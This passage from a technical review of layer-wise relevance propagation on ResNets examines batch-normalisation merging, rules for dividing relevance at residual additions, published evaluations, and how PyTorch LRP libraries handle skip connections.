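| LRP-0 or epsilon with a tiny ε | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| Divide by absolute size | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Treat it as a 1 × 1 convolution under z-plus | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Merge, bias left out | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Merge, bias counted | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| *Gradient × input, for comparison* | −2 | 1 | 3 |

Every row adds up to 2, so conservation offers no help in choosing between them.

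LRP-0 multiplies the relevance by s z / y, which is −1/2 here, so z receives −1, which accounts for the negative scale. If the convolution also uses LRP-0, the inputs receive −2 and 1, the same as after merging when the bias counts as an input. The two approaches give different results only when a layer uses a rule that treats positive and negative contributions differently.

LRP-0 can produce very large factors when s z and t nearly cancel. If t were 1.01, y would be 0.01 and the factor would be −100. A rule that splits relevance in proportion to absolute size avoids this, because its factor, |s z| / (|s z| + |t|), always lies between 0 and 1. With the original t = 3, it is 1/4. But the absolute values discard the sign of the scale, so the first input gets positive relevance again.

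The standard LRP rules work poorly when applied directly to batch normalisation layers in several widely used networks, so researchers have designed special rules for these layers. For DenseNet-121, the reply in *How to add support to DenseNet from torchvision* suggests using the epsilon rule on the normalisation layers as a stopgap. In a demonstration on one photograph of a lighthouse, this gives slightly better heatmaps than no special treatment.

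Guillemot and colleagues compared merging with passing relevance through the batch normalisation layers unchanged. They trained small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and a network with seven convolution layers on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the two treatments gave nearly the same maps for a convolutional network, although merging reduced the relevance inside the loops of a 0 or a 9. On CIFAR-10, merging separated the object from the background much more clearly, especially when the background was cluttered. For fully connected networks with batch normalisation, both treatments failed and marked the whole centre of the image.

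Guillemot and colleagues judged the maps by eye, expecting a good map to mark what a person would look at. This method can't establish that merging makes the maps more faithful to the model.

Local renormalisation layers cannot be merged, so the only alternative to ignoring them is a special rule. Binder and colleagues derived one that approximates the layer by its slope at the current activations. On CIFAR-10 it lowered the pixel-flipping area, where lower is better, by 1.63 with the epsilon rule in the other layers and by 2.31 with alpha-beta. On ImageNet the large gains came only with small values of ε. The area rose by 8.47 with ε = 100, and by 1.98 with alpha-beta at β = 0. The best treatment of the layer therefore depended on the rules in the rest of the network, and the same may be true of batch normalisation.

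### Scores before and after merging

Merging does not change the network's function, so any change in a score must come from the map. *Measurably Stronger Explanation Reliability via Model Canonization* (2022) tested canonization on VGG-16 and ResNet18 with batch normalisation and reports that it improved the explanations. Earlier support for canonization had come only from looking at maps. In both networks the normalisation follows the convolution, which is the easiest case to merge.

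Pahde and colleagues covered more architectures, including DenseNet and EfficientNet. They built a framework for measuring how merging changes the results of different attribution methods, and applied it to photographs from ImageNet and PASCAL VOC and to a test in which a network answers questions about pictures. They also used it to search for the settings that give the best explanations. If a merged network with newly tuned rules scores higher, the improvement could come from the merging or the tuning, so a fair test of merging keeps the rules fixed.

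### Is the merged network the right one to explain?

A good score after merging shows that a particular rule works well on a particular form of the network. The original and merged networks compute the same function, so no test that only changes pixels and measures the output can distinguish them. If a rule scored worse after merging, the cause could equally be the rule or the merging.

The best argument for merging is that the LRP rules for dividing relevance assume neurons that add up weighted inputs and then apply a ReLU. A merged VGG-16 consists of such neurons and pooling layers, and the sign of each merged weight shows whether an input raises or lowers the sum that enters the ReLU. Before merging, a negative batch normalisation scale can reverse a weight's effect on that sum, but the rule still uses the weight's original sign.

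The case for merging is less clear when the normalisation comes before the convolution, because merging then changes the inputs' contributions. Suppose two inputs are both 1, and the normalisation subtracts a stored mean of 2 from the second only. The convolution receives 1 and −1, and with weights of 3 and −1 it outputs 3 + 1 = 4. Alpha-beta with α = 1 and β = 0, which divides relevance among the positive contributions, gives the two inputs 3 and 1. In the merged network the contributions are 3 and −1, with a bias of 2. If the bias is left out of the division, the inputs receive 4 and 0.

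Both versions are true, but they measure the second feature from different baselines. The feature counts against the class. LRP on the merged network measures it from zero, so its presence lowered the output. LRP on the unmerged network measures it from its stored mean, and because the feature is weaker than usual in this image, it raised the output. The merged version is more useful for learning what the presence of a feature did, and the unmerged version for learning what was unusual about this image.

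Merging can also produce more than one network. In DenseNet's dense blocks, a batch normalisation layer sits between two convolutions. It can be merged backwards into the first convolution, or forwards into the second using a thresholded ReLU. *Densenet canonizations* includes both versions. Both remove the artefacts from the maps, and merging backwards first seems to score better, though the description gives no figures. Choosing a version because its maps score better makes the score part of the definition of the explanation, so the score is no longer independent evidence for it.

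Rao and colleagues show that rewriting a network can make its LRP map misleading even when its output stays the same. They built a classifier for a grid of four photographs in which each class score is connected to only one photograph. They then inserted a linear layer with two extra neurons, one that sums the activations from the unconnected photographs and one that computes the negative of that sum. The two cancel in the next layer, so the output does not change. But the z-plus rule passes relevance only through the positive neuron, and assigns nearly all of it to photographs that cannot affect the score.

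Merging the inserted layer with the next one would undo this trick, because the opposite weights add up to zero. But the trick would still work if both extra neurons computed the same sum, each followed by a ReLU, and the next layer gave them opposite weights. Their contributions would still cancel, but the ReLUs would prevent the layers from merging, and z-plus would still propagate relevance through the neuron with the positive weight. Merging adjacent linear layers therefore removes one source of arbitrary differences but does not make LRP implementation invariant.

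For ResNet-50, merging backwards is the natural convention, since every batch normalisation layer directly follows a convolution. The standard rules still don't cover one operation, the addition of the skip connection to the output of each residual branch's last convolution, which now includes the merged bias.

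## How to divide relevance where a skip connection rejoins

At the addition that ends a residual block, LRP must divide relevance between the skip connection and the residual branch. This is difficult because the existing rules give different splits, and some produce large positive and negative scores that may or may not cancel in earlier layers.

### The addition as a layer with weights of 1

An addition is a very small linear layer. It has two inputs, the skip connection's value s and the branch's value b, both weights are 1, and there is no bias. LRP-0 therefore gives each path its signed value divided by the sum:

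R_skip = s / (s + b) × R

R_branch = b / (s + b) × R

With s = 3, b = 1 and a relevance of 1, the skip connection gets 0.75 and the branch 0.25, which seems reasonable. Problems arise when the two values nearly cancel. Suppose the skip connection carries 3 and the branch −2.9, so their sum is 0.1, and the relevance is again 1.

| Division | Skip connection | Branch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed (LRP-0) | 30 | −29 | 1 |
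| Epsilon, ε = 0.1 | 15 | −14.5 | 0.5 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Z-plus | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Equal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| By absolute value | 0.51 | 0.49 | 1 |

Signed division turns a relevance of 1 into scores whose sizes add up to 59. Epsilon halves them but loses half the relevance. The last three rules keep the scores small. Z-plus gives the branch nothing because the branch lowered the sum. Equal division ignores the values. Division in proportion to absolute value gives the branch nearly half, with a positive sign, although the branch cut the output from 3 to 0.1.

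To get the 1 and 0 in the table's z-plus row, the rule has to select positive contributions instead of positive weights. The usual formula, a_j w_jk⁺, drops negative weights and assumes that the inputs are not negative. At an addition, both weights are positive, but the branch can output a negative value because no ReLU follows its last convolution. The usual formula then drops nothing and gives 30 and −29 again. The gamma rule has the same problem, since it multiplies both weights by 1 + γ and the factor cancels.

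In the 12 ResNet-50 blocks with an identity skip connection, signed division, z-plus and division by absolute value all give the same shares unless the branch's value is negative. This is because the skip value has already passed through a ReLU, so it can't be negative. Another ReLU follows the addition, so a neuron has relevance to divide only if the sum is positive. In the four blocks with a projection, either path can be negative. If both are, the ReLU outputs zero and there is no relevance to divide.

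### When the large scores cancel

Scores of 30 and −29 look absurd, but they do no harm if LRP-0 runs through the whole network. To see why, take a block with two inputs, h_1 = 3 and h_2 = 1. The skip connection carries h_1, and the branch computes 0.1 h_2 − h_1, which is −2.9. (A real branch has ReLUs between its convolutions. This one is a single linear layer to keep the arithmetic short.) The block's output is

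h_1 + 0.1 h_2 − h_1 = 0.1 h_2 = 0.1

So h_1 has no effect on the output at all. The skip connection adds it and the branch takes it away again.

LRP-0 gets this right. The skip connection passes its 30 to h_1. The branch divides its −29 in proportion to the contributions 0.1 and −3, which gives 1 to h_2 and −30 to h_1. The 30 and −30 cancel at h_1, leaving 0 for h_1 and 1 for h_2.

They no longer cancel if the branch uses a different rule. Z-plus sends the whole −29 to h_2, the only input with a positive contribution, so nothing offsets the 30 at h_1.

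| Division at the addition | Rule in the branch | h_1 | h_2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | LRP-0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.1 | LRP-0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Signed | z-plus | 30 | −29 | 1 |
| Equal | LRP-0 | 1.02 | −0.02 | 1 |
| Z-plus | z-plus | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Equal | z-plus | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| By absolute value | z-plus | 0.51 | 0.49 | 1 |

Six of the seven rows conserve relevance, but only one of those six gives the correct map. The epsilon row has the right proportions but does not conserve relevance. Using z-plus at both places gives all the relevance to the input that doesn't matter.

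LRP-0 handles the addition correctly, but on deep networks it produces the same speckled maps as gradient × input. The composites that give cleaner maps use z-plus or similar rules in the convolutions, and those rules break the cancellation that signed division relies on. A composite therefore needs a less extreme way to divide relevance at the additions, but the network's arithmetic doesn't determine which one to use.

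### Sixteen divisions in a row

Equal division sends half of the relevance at each block through the branch and half through the skip connection. ResNet-50 has 16 blocks, so the share that avoids every branch is (1/2)^16, or about 0.0015%. On average, relevance goes through eight branches, and 92% of it goes through between five and eleven.

These figures hold for every image and any trained weights, as long as the rules in the branches conserve relevance. If relevance is divided in proportion to absolute value, the figures depend on the image and the weights. For example, if the skip connection's value were twice the size of the branch's at every addition, about 0.15% of the relevance would avoid all the branches, and the average would fall to 5.3 branches.

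The gradient seems to flow mostly through shorter paths than relevance does under equal division. In the 54-block network that Veit and colleagues studied, almost all of the gradient came from paths with 5 to 17 branches, whereas equal division would centre relevance on paths with 27. Equal division therefore builds in an assumption about path lengths, though the comparison doesn't prove it wrong, since relevance and gradient measure different things.

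### Does LRP cover projections?

Otsuki and colleagues write that the original LRP applies to identity skip connections but can't be applied directly to skip connections that change the size of the data. Pahde and colleagues call ResNet one of the "simple architectures" for which canonization is straightforward. On a quick reading, the two teams seem to disagree about whether applying LRP to ResNet is still an open problem.

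The claim about projections is mathematically incorrect. A projection is a 1 × 1 convolution followed by batch normalisation, and merging the two gives a single convolution, so any LRP rule for convolutions applies. Because of the stride, three in four input positions receive no relevance through the projection, but those positions also contributed nothing to its output.

LRP's rules link consecutive layers, but they can be applied to a skip connection, which jumps over several layers, if the network is redrawn. Neurons added beside each layer of the branch copy the block's input forward. Each copying neuron has one input, so any rule that conserves relevance passes all of the neuron's relevance to that input. In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) avoid the redrawing by defining the rules for any network without loops,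 including those with skip connections.

A rule specifically for the addition had also been published before 2024. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) applied signed division to the skip connections of transformers, the architecture behind most language models. It reports that the total stays constant while the scores on the two paths "may explode", as in the example with 30 and −29. To prevent this, it rescales the scores so that each path's total stays within bounds and the two totals still add up to the same overall total. Individual scores within a path can still be large, because positive and negative scores cancel in the path's total.

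Pahde and colleagues are right about merging batch normalisation into the convolutions. But merging leaves all 16 additions in place and doesn't change the values being added. A skip value of 3 is still added to a branch value of −2.9. The two papers therefore don't contradict each other, and neither shows that a ResNet has one obvious LRP map.

Even after choosing z-plus, the result depends on whether the branch's last convolution and the addition are treated as one layer or two. Both are linear, so either choice is possible. Suppose the branch's −2.9 is the sum of two contributions in that convolution, 2 and −4.9. With two layers, the skip connection gets all the relevance. With one layer, the positive contributions are 3 from the skip connection and 2 from the branch, so the skip connection gets 0.6 of the relevance and the branch gets 0.4. The network computes the same function in both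 cases, and LRP-0 gives the same result for both.

### Attempts to avoid small denominators

Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, tried the epsilon rule on the ResNet50 from Keras and found that the numbers overflowed unless ε was greater than 1. Values that large gave bad maps. In the example, ε = 1 would absorb 91% of the relevance at a single addition. The gamma rule also gave very poor maps on this network.

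A small denominator causes problems only when the relevance being divided is large. With LRP-0 throughout, a neuron's relevance is its activation times its gradient, so a small sum normally comes with a small relevance. If the two paths contribute 3 and −2.9, the sum is 0.1. With a gradient of 1, the relevance is also 0.1, and the paths get 3 and −2.9. If the relevance were 1, they would get 30 and −29.

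The epsilon formula that Nyiri and Gibaru print allows this in two ways. It leaves out the bias, so a neuron with a large activation can have a tiny denominator. It also adds ε even when the sum is negative, so a sum of −0.1 with ε = 0.1 causes a division by zero. In a VGG, a neuron with relevance has passed a ReLU, so its sum is positive, biases aside. In a ResNet, the last convolution of a branch feeds the addition directly, so neurons with negative sums can have relevance. If Nyiri and Gibaru's software follows the printed formula, this may partly explain the overflow. The safer version of the rule gives ε the same sign as the sum.

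Their own method, Relative LRP, removes the denominators. The score that neuron j passes to its input i is

w_ij × a_i × (score of j) / (number of inputs to j)

apart from a further factor for the size of the layer. Dividing by a count can't cause an overflow, but the scores no longer add up to the logit. Nyiri and Gibaru accept this because they only want the scores to be correct relative to each other within a layer.

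In a residual block, the branch's scores go through three convolutions, each of which changes their scale, while an identity skip connection leaves its scores unchanged. Without rescaling, the skip connection's scores would be much larger than the branch's when the two sets are added at the block's input. Relative LRP therefore first rescales each path's scores so that their total at the block's input equals their total at its output. If a branch's scores total 10 at the output and 0.02 at the input, Relative LRP multiplies the input scores by 500.

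Nyiri and Gibaru show artefacts in the maps when they leave out the rescaling. They link similar artefacts in another team's maps mostly to projections, where the backward step spreads a small array of scores over a larger one. Rescaling makes the resulting grid pattern less dominant if the projection's scores were too large, but it can't put scores on the positions the projection skipped.

Both paths appear to start from the same scores at the block's output, so the rescaling implicitly gives them equal total weight, much as equal division does. It also reintroduces a denominator, the path's total at the block's input, which can be close to zero when positive and negative scores cancel. Nyiri and Gibaru acknowledge this exception in their abstract.

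They tested the method on ResNet50 by blacking out all but the highest-scoring pixels and measuring accuracy. Relative LRP did better than alpha-beta, the only other LRP rule in the comparison. They had excluded epsilon and gamma as unusable, so the test doesn't compare Relative LRP with a well-tuned composite.

Ngorima, Helberg and Davel (2026), in *REACH*, respond to the same problem by using gradient × input, which avoids LRP's divisions altogether. Their network has five residual blocks and estimates how a radio signal changes on its way between vehicles. They point out that the epsilon rule divides by the sum of the two paths plus ε. When the paths cancel, ε dominates the denominator, and the scores reflect the constant more than the network.

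The argument is sound, but it is about numerical precision. In a ReLU network, gradient × input gives the same map as LRP-0, so in the example it also assigns 30 (3 × 10) and −29 (−2.9 × 10). It avoids the rounding errors and the loss to ε, but its map is just as speckled. Ngorima and colleagues also object that LRP can't handle their network's weight normalisation, which stores weights as a length and a direction. This objection is less convincing, because the length and direction are fixed after training and one can compute ordinary weights from them.

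Their results suggest that gradient × input worked mainly because of the gradient. When they retrained the network on 1,020 of its 5,200 input values, choosing those values by the size of the gradient alone worked about as well as choosing them by gradient × input. Choosing them by the size of the input did worse than choosing at random. Radio signals are very different from photographs, so these results are weak evidence about which map is best for an image classifier.

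### A test on ResNet-50

Otsuki and colleagues tested the division most directly, by comparing equal division, which they call symmetric splitting, with division in proportion to absolute value, which they call ratio-based splitting. They use absolute values because, in a block with an identity skip connection, the branch's output is the change the block makes to its input. A large change in either direction then counts as a large contribution from the branch. On this reading, relevance measures how much a path was involved, and its sign no longer shows whether the path helped or hindered.

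Their final method divides relevance in proportion to absolute value at every addition, including those with identity skip connections. It uses z-plus for the convolutions, pooling layers and linear layer, and passes relevance unchanged through ReLUs and batch normalisation. Finally, Heat Quantization rounds the scores in the finished map down to a small number of evenly spaced levels, using a setting of eight.

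They tested it on two ResNet-50s, one trained on ImageNet and one on CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. They drew 1,000 images from each dataset and computed the insertion score minus the deletion score, in percentage points.

| Method | Insertion, ImageNet | Deletion, ImageNet | Difference, ImageNet | Difference, CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP baseline (epsilon) | 9.5 | 8.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
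| Integrated Gradients | 5.2 | 6.2 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 11.5 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 49.7 | 12.6 | 37.1 | 45.3 |
| Their method | 56.3 | 1.8 | 54.5 | 58.2 |

The other results suggest that the new division rule accounts for only a small part of the jump from 1.1 to 54.5.

The ImageNet experiments compared four versions of the division rule, all with Heat Quantization. In two of them, identity skip connections received no relevance, so the rule applied only to the four blocks with projections.

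| Division | Identity skip connections | Insertion | Deletion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | receive nothing | 0.543 | 0.033 | 0.510 |
| By absolute value | receive nothing | 0.543 | 0.033 | 0.510 |
| Equal | receive a share | 0.553 | 0.036 | 0.517 |
| By absolute value | receive a share | 0.563 | 0.018 | 0.545 |

The best version beats the worst by only 0.035. In the first two rows, changing the division at the projections did not change the result to three decimal places, even though the original LRP supposedly couldn't handle projections. Ignoring 12 of the 16 skip connections still gave 0.510.

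Adding Heat Quantization, the rounding step, raised the difference from 0.376 to 0.510. This increase of 0.134 is nearly four times the 0.035 gained by changing the division rule at skip connections. The 0.510 matches the versions in which identity skip connections receive no relevance, so the test apparently used one of those instead of the final method. Before rounding, the LRP map scored 0.376 and Grad-CAM 0.371, which is practically a tie, so most of the final method's 0.174 lead over Grad-CAM appeared with the rounding.

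The gain from rounding is odd because insertion and deletion depend only on the order of the pixels. Rounding down can make two different scores equal, but it can never reverse their order. The improvement must therefore come from the order in which the software takes tied pixels. There are probably many ties. Otsuki and colleagues introduced rounding because relevance was concentrating too heavily in a few places, and evenly spaced levels would then put most other pixels in the lowest one. If the software takes ties row by row, for instance, it inserts connected strips of the image instead of scattered pixels. The network may recognise strips more easily, in which case the gain would come from the test rather than from a better explanation. Applying the same rounding to the Grad-CAM maps would show whether they gain as well.

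A score of 1.1 is close to what a random map would get. The test replaces missing pixels with zeros whether it inserts or deletes pixels, so inserting a random half and deleting a random half produce the same kind of image, and the expected difference is zero. The low scores for gradient methods are also partly due to the test's set-up. Muzellec and colleagues measured 0.24, or 24 points, for Integrated Gradients on a ResNet-50 with their own version of the test.

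Otsuki and colleagues tried a second baseline that resembles the usual composites, with the epsilon rule after the eighth residual block and the alpha-beta rule (α = 1, β = 0) before it. It also scored 1.1. The same mixture combined with their division and rounding scored 64.4, 9.9 points better than their main method. So the choice of convolution rules affected the score almost three times as much as the choice among the four versions of the division.

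Rounding alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 1.1 and 64.4, which suggests that the baseline went badly wrong, probably at the additions. Signed division combined with alpha-beta in the branches could leave large scores uncancelled, as in the example with h_1 and h_2. A program that copied the relevance to both paths would double it at every block. It isn't possible to tell from the scores which of these happened. A more informative baseline would merge the batch normalisation and use plain z-plus at the additions, which needs no new rule.

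Passing relevance through batch normalisation layers unchanged can reverse a map where a channel has a negative scale. It also ignores the shift. Division by absolute value uses the branch's output after the shift, so a branch can receive a large share because of a constant, and LRP then assigns that share to pixels that didn't contribute to it. All the tested versions treat batch normalisation this way, so comparing them with each other is still fair, but their scores don't show which division would work best on a network with batch normalisation merged into the convolutions.

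Dividing relevance by absolute value reduced the relevance scattered over the background but produced grid patterns, which Otsuki and colleagues don't explain. The grids may appear because this division sends more relevance along the skip connections wherever their values are larger than the branches', and skip connections don't blur a grid as the branches do. On 311 of the 1,000 ImageNet images, the method scored no better than Grad-CAM's average. Among the 100 worst cases, the marked area was too small in 40, too large in 25 and in the wrong place in 35.

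### What conservation guarantees

Otsuki and colleagues present conservation as central to a valid explanation. Their method starts from the predicted probability, and they checked on 100 images that the relevance added up to that probability at the pixels, the first residual block and the last residual block alike. This confirms that the program does what they intended, but it can't show that one way of dividing relevance is better than another, because equal division would also pass. The rounding step then changes the relevance values, so the maps that scored 54.5 no longer have to add up to the probability.

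Gibaru and Nyiri treat relevance as a flow through the network, like current through a circuit. The relevance that enters a hidden neuron must leave it, and the total that reaches the inputs and biases must equal the logit. Very many flows meet these conditions, so conservation alone does not determine how to divide relevance. To select a flow, the user supplies a reference that specifies the proportions in which each neuron should divide its relevance. Relative entropy then measures how far a flow's proportions are from the reference, and it is zero when they match.

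Their theorem says that exactly one conserving flow has a relative entropy of zero if the reference values at each neuron don't add up to zero. This flow is LRP-0 when the reference is the signed contributions and z-plus when it is the positive contributions. Alpha-beta has its own reference. This links LRP to optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to move quantities from one place to another.

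The theorem covers additions without special treatment, but it doesn't help to choose between the divisions. Equal division is the optimal flow for a reference with equal values, and division by absolute value is optimal for a reference of absolute values, so choosing the reference already determines the rule. Gibaru and Nyiri state that the theorem neither determines which reference to use nor guarantees faithfulness.

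They also measured the distance to the reference differently, comparing the amounts on individual connections instead of the proportions at each neuron. This gives a new method, Sinkhorn Relevance Propagation, which takes whole paths into account. Suppose an output of 5 receives 4 from one hidden neuron and 1 from another, and each hidden neuron receives 1 from the same input. Z-plus uses only the last step and divides the 5 into 4 and 1. The new method balances both steps and gives about 3.3 and 1.7. But doubling a hidden neuron's activation and halving its outgoing weights changes the result, even though the network still computes the same function.

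They used 200 photographs to compare the rules on VGG-16. To measure faithfulness, they blurred patches of each image in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant patch and once with the least relevant, and took the area between the two resulting curves.

| Rule on VGG-16 | Share of the logit left with biases | Faithfulness | Correlation between the maps for the top two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
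| LRP-0 | 92% | 0.053 | 0.76 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 32% | 0.431 | 1.00 |
| Z-plus | 16% | 0.431 | 1.00 |
| Sinkhorn Relevance Propagation | 9% | 0.329 | 1.00 |
| Random map | | −0.001 | |

All four rules conserved the logit to about one part in a million, counting the biases, but their faithfulness differed by a factor of eight. The highest faithfulness is not enough to choose a rule either, because z-plus and alpha-beta each ranked the pixels almost identically for the predicted class and the runner-up. Their maps show where the network found evidence, but little about why it preferred one class to the other. Gibaru and Nyiri note that faithfulness tests of this kind give higher scores to maps that cover the object.

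ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent image classifier with residual additions, has no ReLU after those additions, so a neuron can hold relevance even when both paths are negative. Z-plus passes relevance only to positive contributions, so this relevance is lost. In the median image, the loss was 45% of the logit. The ReLU at the end of each ResNet-50 block prevents this, but ResNet50V2 has no ReLU there and could be affected.

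Gibaru and Nyiri repaired the rule by dividing relevance among the negative contributions wherever there are no positive ones. The repaired z-plus conserved the logit and had a faithfulness of 0.216. LRP-0, which did eight times worse than z-plus on VGG-16, also reached 0.216 on this network. The best rule in the test, at 0.249, was a version of alpha-beta that gives positive contributions more weight in more active neurons. Alpha-beta with α = 2 and β = 1 also conserved the logit, but the absolute values of its positive and negative scores added up to 21 times the logit in the median image.

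## Making LRP run on a ResNet in software

Several LRP libraries apply no rule for dividing relevance at the additions in a standard PyTorch ResNet unless the user changes the network first. They still produce a heatmap, so the problem is easy to miss.

### How software replaces the backward pass

A PyTorch network consists of layer objects called modules, such as a convolution or a ReLU. As the network runs, PyTorch records every operation so that it can compute gradients afterwards. LRP libraries reuse this gradient computation but modify it at each module so that it propagates relevance instead of gradients.

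The epsilon rule needs little code, as the documentation of LXT, an LRP library for transformers, shows. The program runs the layer, divides each output's relevance by the output plus ε, backpropagates the results through the layer, and multiplies them by the layer's inputs. For the earlier neuron with inputs 3 and 4, weights 2 and −1, and an output and relevance of 2, the division gives 1 if ε is negligible. The backward step gives 2 and −1, and multiplying by the inputs gives 6 and −4. The same steps implement z-plus if the negative weight is first set to zero. The output is then 6, the division gives 1/3, and the inputs receive relevance of 2 and 0.

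Libraries insert this code in different ways. Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers* explains that the library uses hooks, which are functions PyTorch calls when a module runs. A forward hook records the module's input and output, and other hooks replace the gradient. Captum, a general explanation library for PyTorch, also uses hooks but runs the network forward twice, once to adjust the weights to each rule and once to pass the original activations through the adjusted layers. LXT supplies replacement functions with their own backward pass, and tdhook temporarily replaces a module's forward function. In all four, a rule must attach to a module or a function call.

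### What goes wrong on a standard ResNet

In torchvision's residual block, the two paths meet in the line `out += identity`, which is an operation on two arrays and not a module, so no hook can attach to it. According to Zennit's documentation, only rules change the gradient, so an operation without a rule keeps its ordinary gradient. The addition therefore passes the full relevance to both paths. If the paths conserve the relevance they receive, the total doubles at every block. ResNet-50 has 16 blocks, so the total is multiplied by 65,536, and a logit of 10 produces pixel scores that add up to 655,360.

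The heatmap still looks normal because copying enlarges every score by the same factor. Every path from the logit to the pixels crosses all 16 additions, whether it takes the skip connection or the branch. Dividing the map by 65,536 gives exactly the map that equal division would produce. Zennit's *Image Classification with VGG and ResNet* uses this in a demonstration that leaves the additions of a ResNet18 unchanged, and it describes the result as attributing the residual connections equally.

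Copying also ranks the pixels in the same order as equal division, so the two get the same insertion and deletion scores. Equal division did well in Otsuki and colleagues' own test, so copying is unlikely to have caused the near-random LRP baseline they reported. Large signed scores that failed to cancel are a more likely cause.

Batch normalisation without a rule does more damage. Its ordinary gradient is the scale s, so the software multiplies the relevance by s. In the earlier example of a neuron with inputs 2 and 1, a scale of −1 and a relevance of 2, the relevance becomes −2, and z-plus assigns all of it to the first input. Each channel has its own scale, so this error changes the map's pattern as well as its overall magnitude. It also changes the balance between the two paths, because the branch has three normalisation layers and an identity skip connection has none.

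Another obstacle is that each ResNet-50 block calls the same ReLU object three times. A rule that stores activations on the object keeps only those from the last call. In the first set of blocks, these have 256 channels, while those from the two earlier calls have 64. The LRP composites in Zennit avoid the problem by passing relevance through ReLUs unchanged, which requires no stored activations. DeepLIFT needs the activations at each ReLU, so its users have to give each call its own ReLU object.

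In-place operations, which save memory by writing a result over one of the inputs, can also corrupt the values that a hook has stored. Examples are the line `out += identity` and torchvision's ReLUs. If a hook has kept a reference to the branch's output of −2.9 and the skip connection carries 3, the addition changes the stored value to 0.1. Splitting the relevance in proportion to absolute value would then give the branch 3% instead of 49%. PyTorch raises an error when an in-place operation overwrites an array that it saved for its own gradients, but it doesn't check arrays that a hook has stored separately. Switching off the in-place option and storing copies prevents the problem.

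### What the libraries support

Captum has a table of supported modules and stops with an error if it finds any other type. Every module in torchvision's ResNet-50 is in the table, so the network passes. The check covers only modules, so the network's 16 residual additions raise no error, even though Captum has no rule for them. PyTorch's ordinary backward pass copies whatever arrives at each addition to both paths.

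Captum includes an addition module with the epsilon rule, but the user has to rewrite the residual block to call it. Captum also uses the epsilon rule by default for convolutions, batch normalisation, pooling and linear layers. If the user replaces the additions with this module and ε is tiny, the result should be close to gradient × input, with the same speckle. To get cleaner maps, the user has to set other rules layer by layer.

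Captum's source code already multiplies the pixel scores by the output score. However, the documentation page Captum's *LRP* states that the scores add up to 1 and that users should multiply them by the output score to compare them with other methods. Following this advice would apply the multiplication twice, giving a total of 100 for a logit of 10.

Zennit has a ResNetCanonizer for torchvision's ResNets. It merges the batch normalisation layers into the convolutions and changes each block's forward function so that a module called Sum performs the addition. The built-in LRP composites then apply the Norm rule to this module, splitting relevance between the paths in proportion to their signed contributions to the sum.

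This default needs care because the composite EpsilonPlusFlat combines signed division at the additions with z-plus in the convolutions. In the earlier example with a skip value of 3 and a branch value of −2.9, this left scores of 30 and −29 that never cancelled. Users can assign a different rule to Sum, which is the main benefit of having the module. The tutorial's heatmaps don't help to judge the default, because the option for trained weights is switched off there and the networks have random weights.

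The canonizer is also specific to torchvision's block classes. On a ResNet from another library, the part that merges batch normalisation may still work while the additions stay unchanged. The user would then get equal division instead of signed division, and the result would be 65,536 times too large, with no warning.

The **LXT** documentation tells users to replace every operation whose gradient differs from the LRP rule. Code that adds a residual has to call `add2` instead, which LXT lists as the epsilon rule for two arrays. This function is not specific to transformers, so it could be used in a ResNet. However, *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) lists only transformers among the architectures that LXT supports.

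**iNNvestigate** is an older library that works with Keras, where the additions in ResNet50 are layer objects that LRP rules can be attached to. The lack of such objects is mainly a PyTorch problem. Lee and Millan Arias repeat the view of Zennit's developers that LRP is difficult to customise in both iNNvestigate and Captum.

Lee and Millan Arias's program, DynamicLRP, applies rules for 47 basic operations to PyTorch's record of the computation, rather than to modules. This record includes additions along with the other operations. But PyTorch doesn't store the two inputs to an addition, because the gradient doesn't depend on them, and the LRP rule needs both.

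DynamicLRP therefore postpones the division. It follows both paths back until it finds stored values, recomputes the two inputs of the addition from them, and then divides the relevance between the inputs in proportion to their absolute values. This search can get stuck in a residual block because one path can't continue until the relevance is divided, the division needs a value from the other path, and the program can't reach that value until relevance has arrived along the first path. DynamicLRP resolves this by letting the search run ahead of the normal order.

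| Library | Addition in an unmodified ResNet | Batch normalisation | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | no rule and no error | epsilon | replace each addition with Captum's module |
| Zennit without a canonizer | copies relevance to both paths | multiplies relevance by the scale | add the canonizer or set rules by hand |
| Zennit with ResNetCanonizer | signed division | merged | none for torchvision's ResNets |
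| LXT | copies relevance to both paths | merge it beforehand | replace each addition with add2 |
| DynamicLRP | division by absolute value | has its own rule | none |

### One residual block, step by step

The procedure below works with any division rule. The function `divide` stands for that rule, and `conv_rule` for the LRP rule in the convolutions.

```
# Once, before explaining any image
for each convolution in the block, including a projection:
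    merge the batch normalisation that follows it

# Forward pass, with block input h
b = branch(h)        # output of the last convolution, before the addition
s = skip(h)          # h itself, or projection(h)
store copies of b, s and the input of every convolution
output = relu(b + s)

# Backward pass, with relevance R at the output
R_b, R_s = divide(R, b, s)
for each convolution in the branch, from last to first:
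    R_b = conv_rule(R_b, stored input)
if the skip connection is a projection:
    R_s = conv_rule(R_s, h)
R_h = R_b + R_s      # relevance at the block's input
```

The two shares of relevance stay separate until both reach the block's input, which is the only place where they refer to the same neurons and so can be added. Relevance passes through the ReLUs unchanged.

Under equal division, that treatment of ReLUs lets relevance pass through inactive neurons. If the skip value is 0 and the branch value is 2, the skip connection still receives half the relevance, which then passes through a neuron that the previous block's ReLU had set to 0. Using the ReLU's ordinary gradient would block this half, but the total relevance would then fall. Signed division and division by absolute value avoid the problem because they give no relevance to a value of 0.

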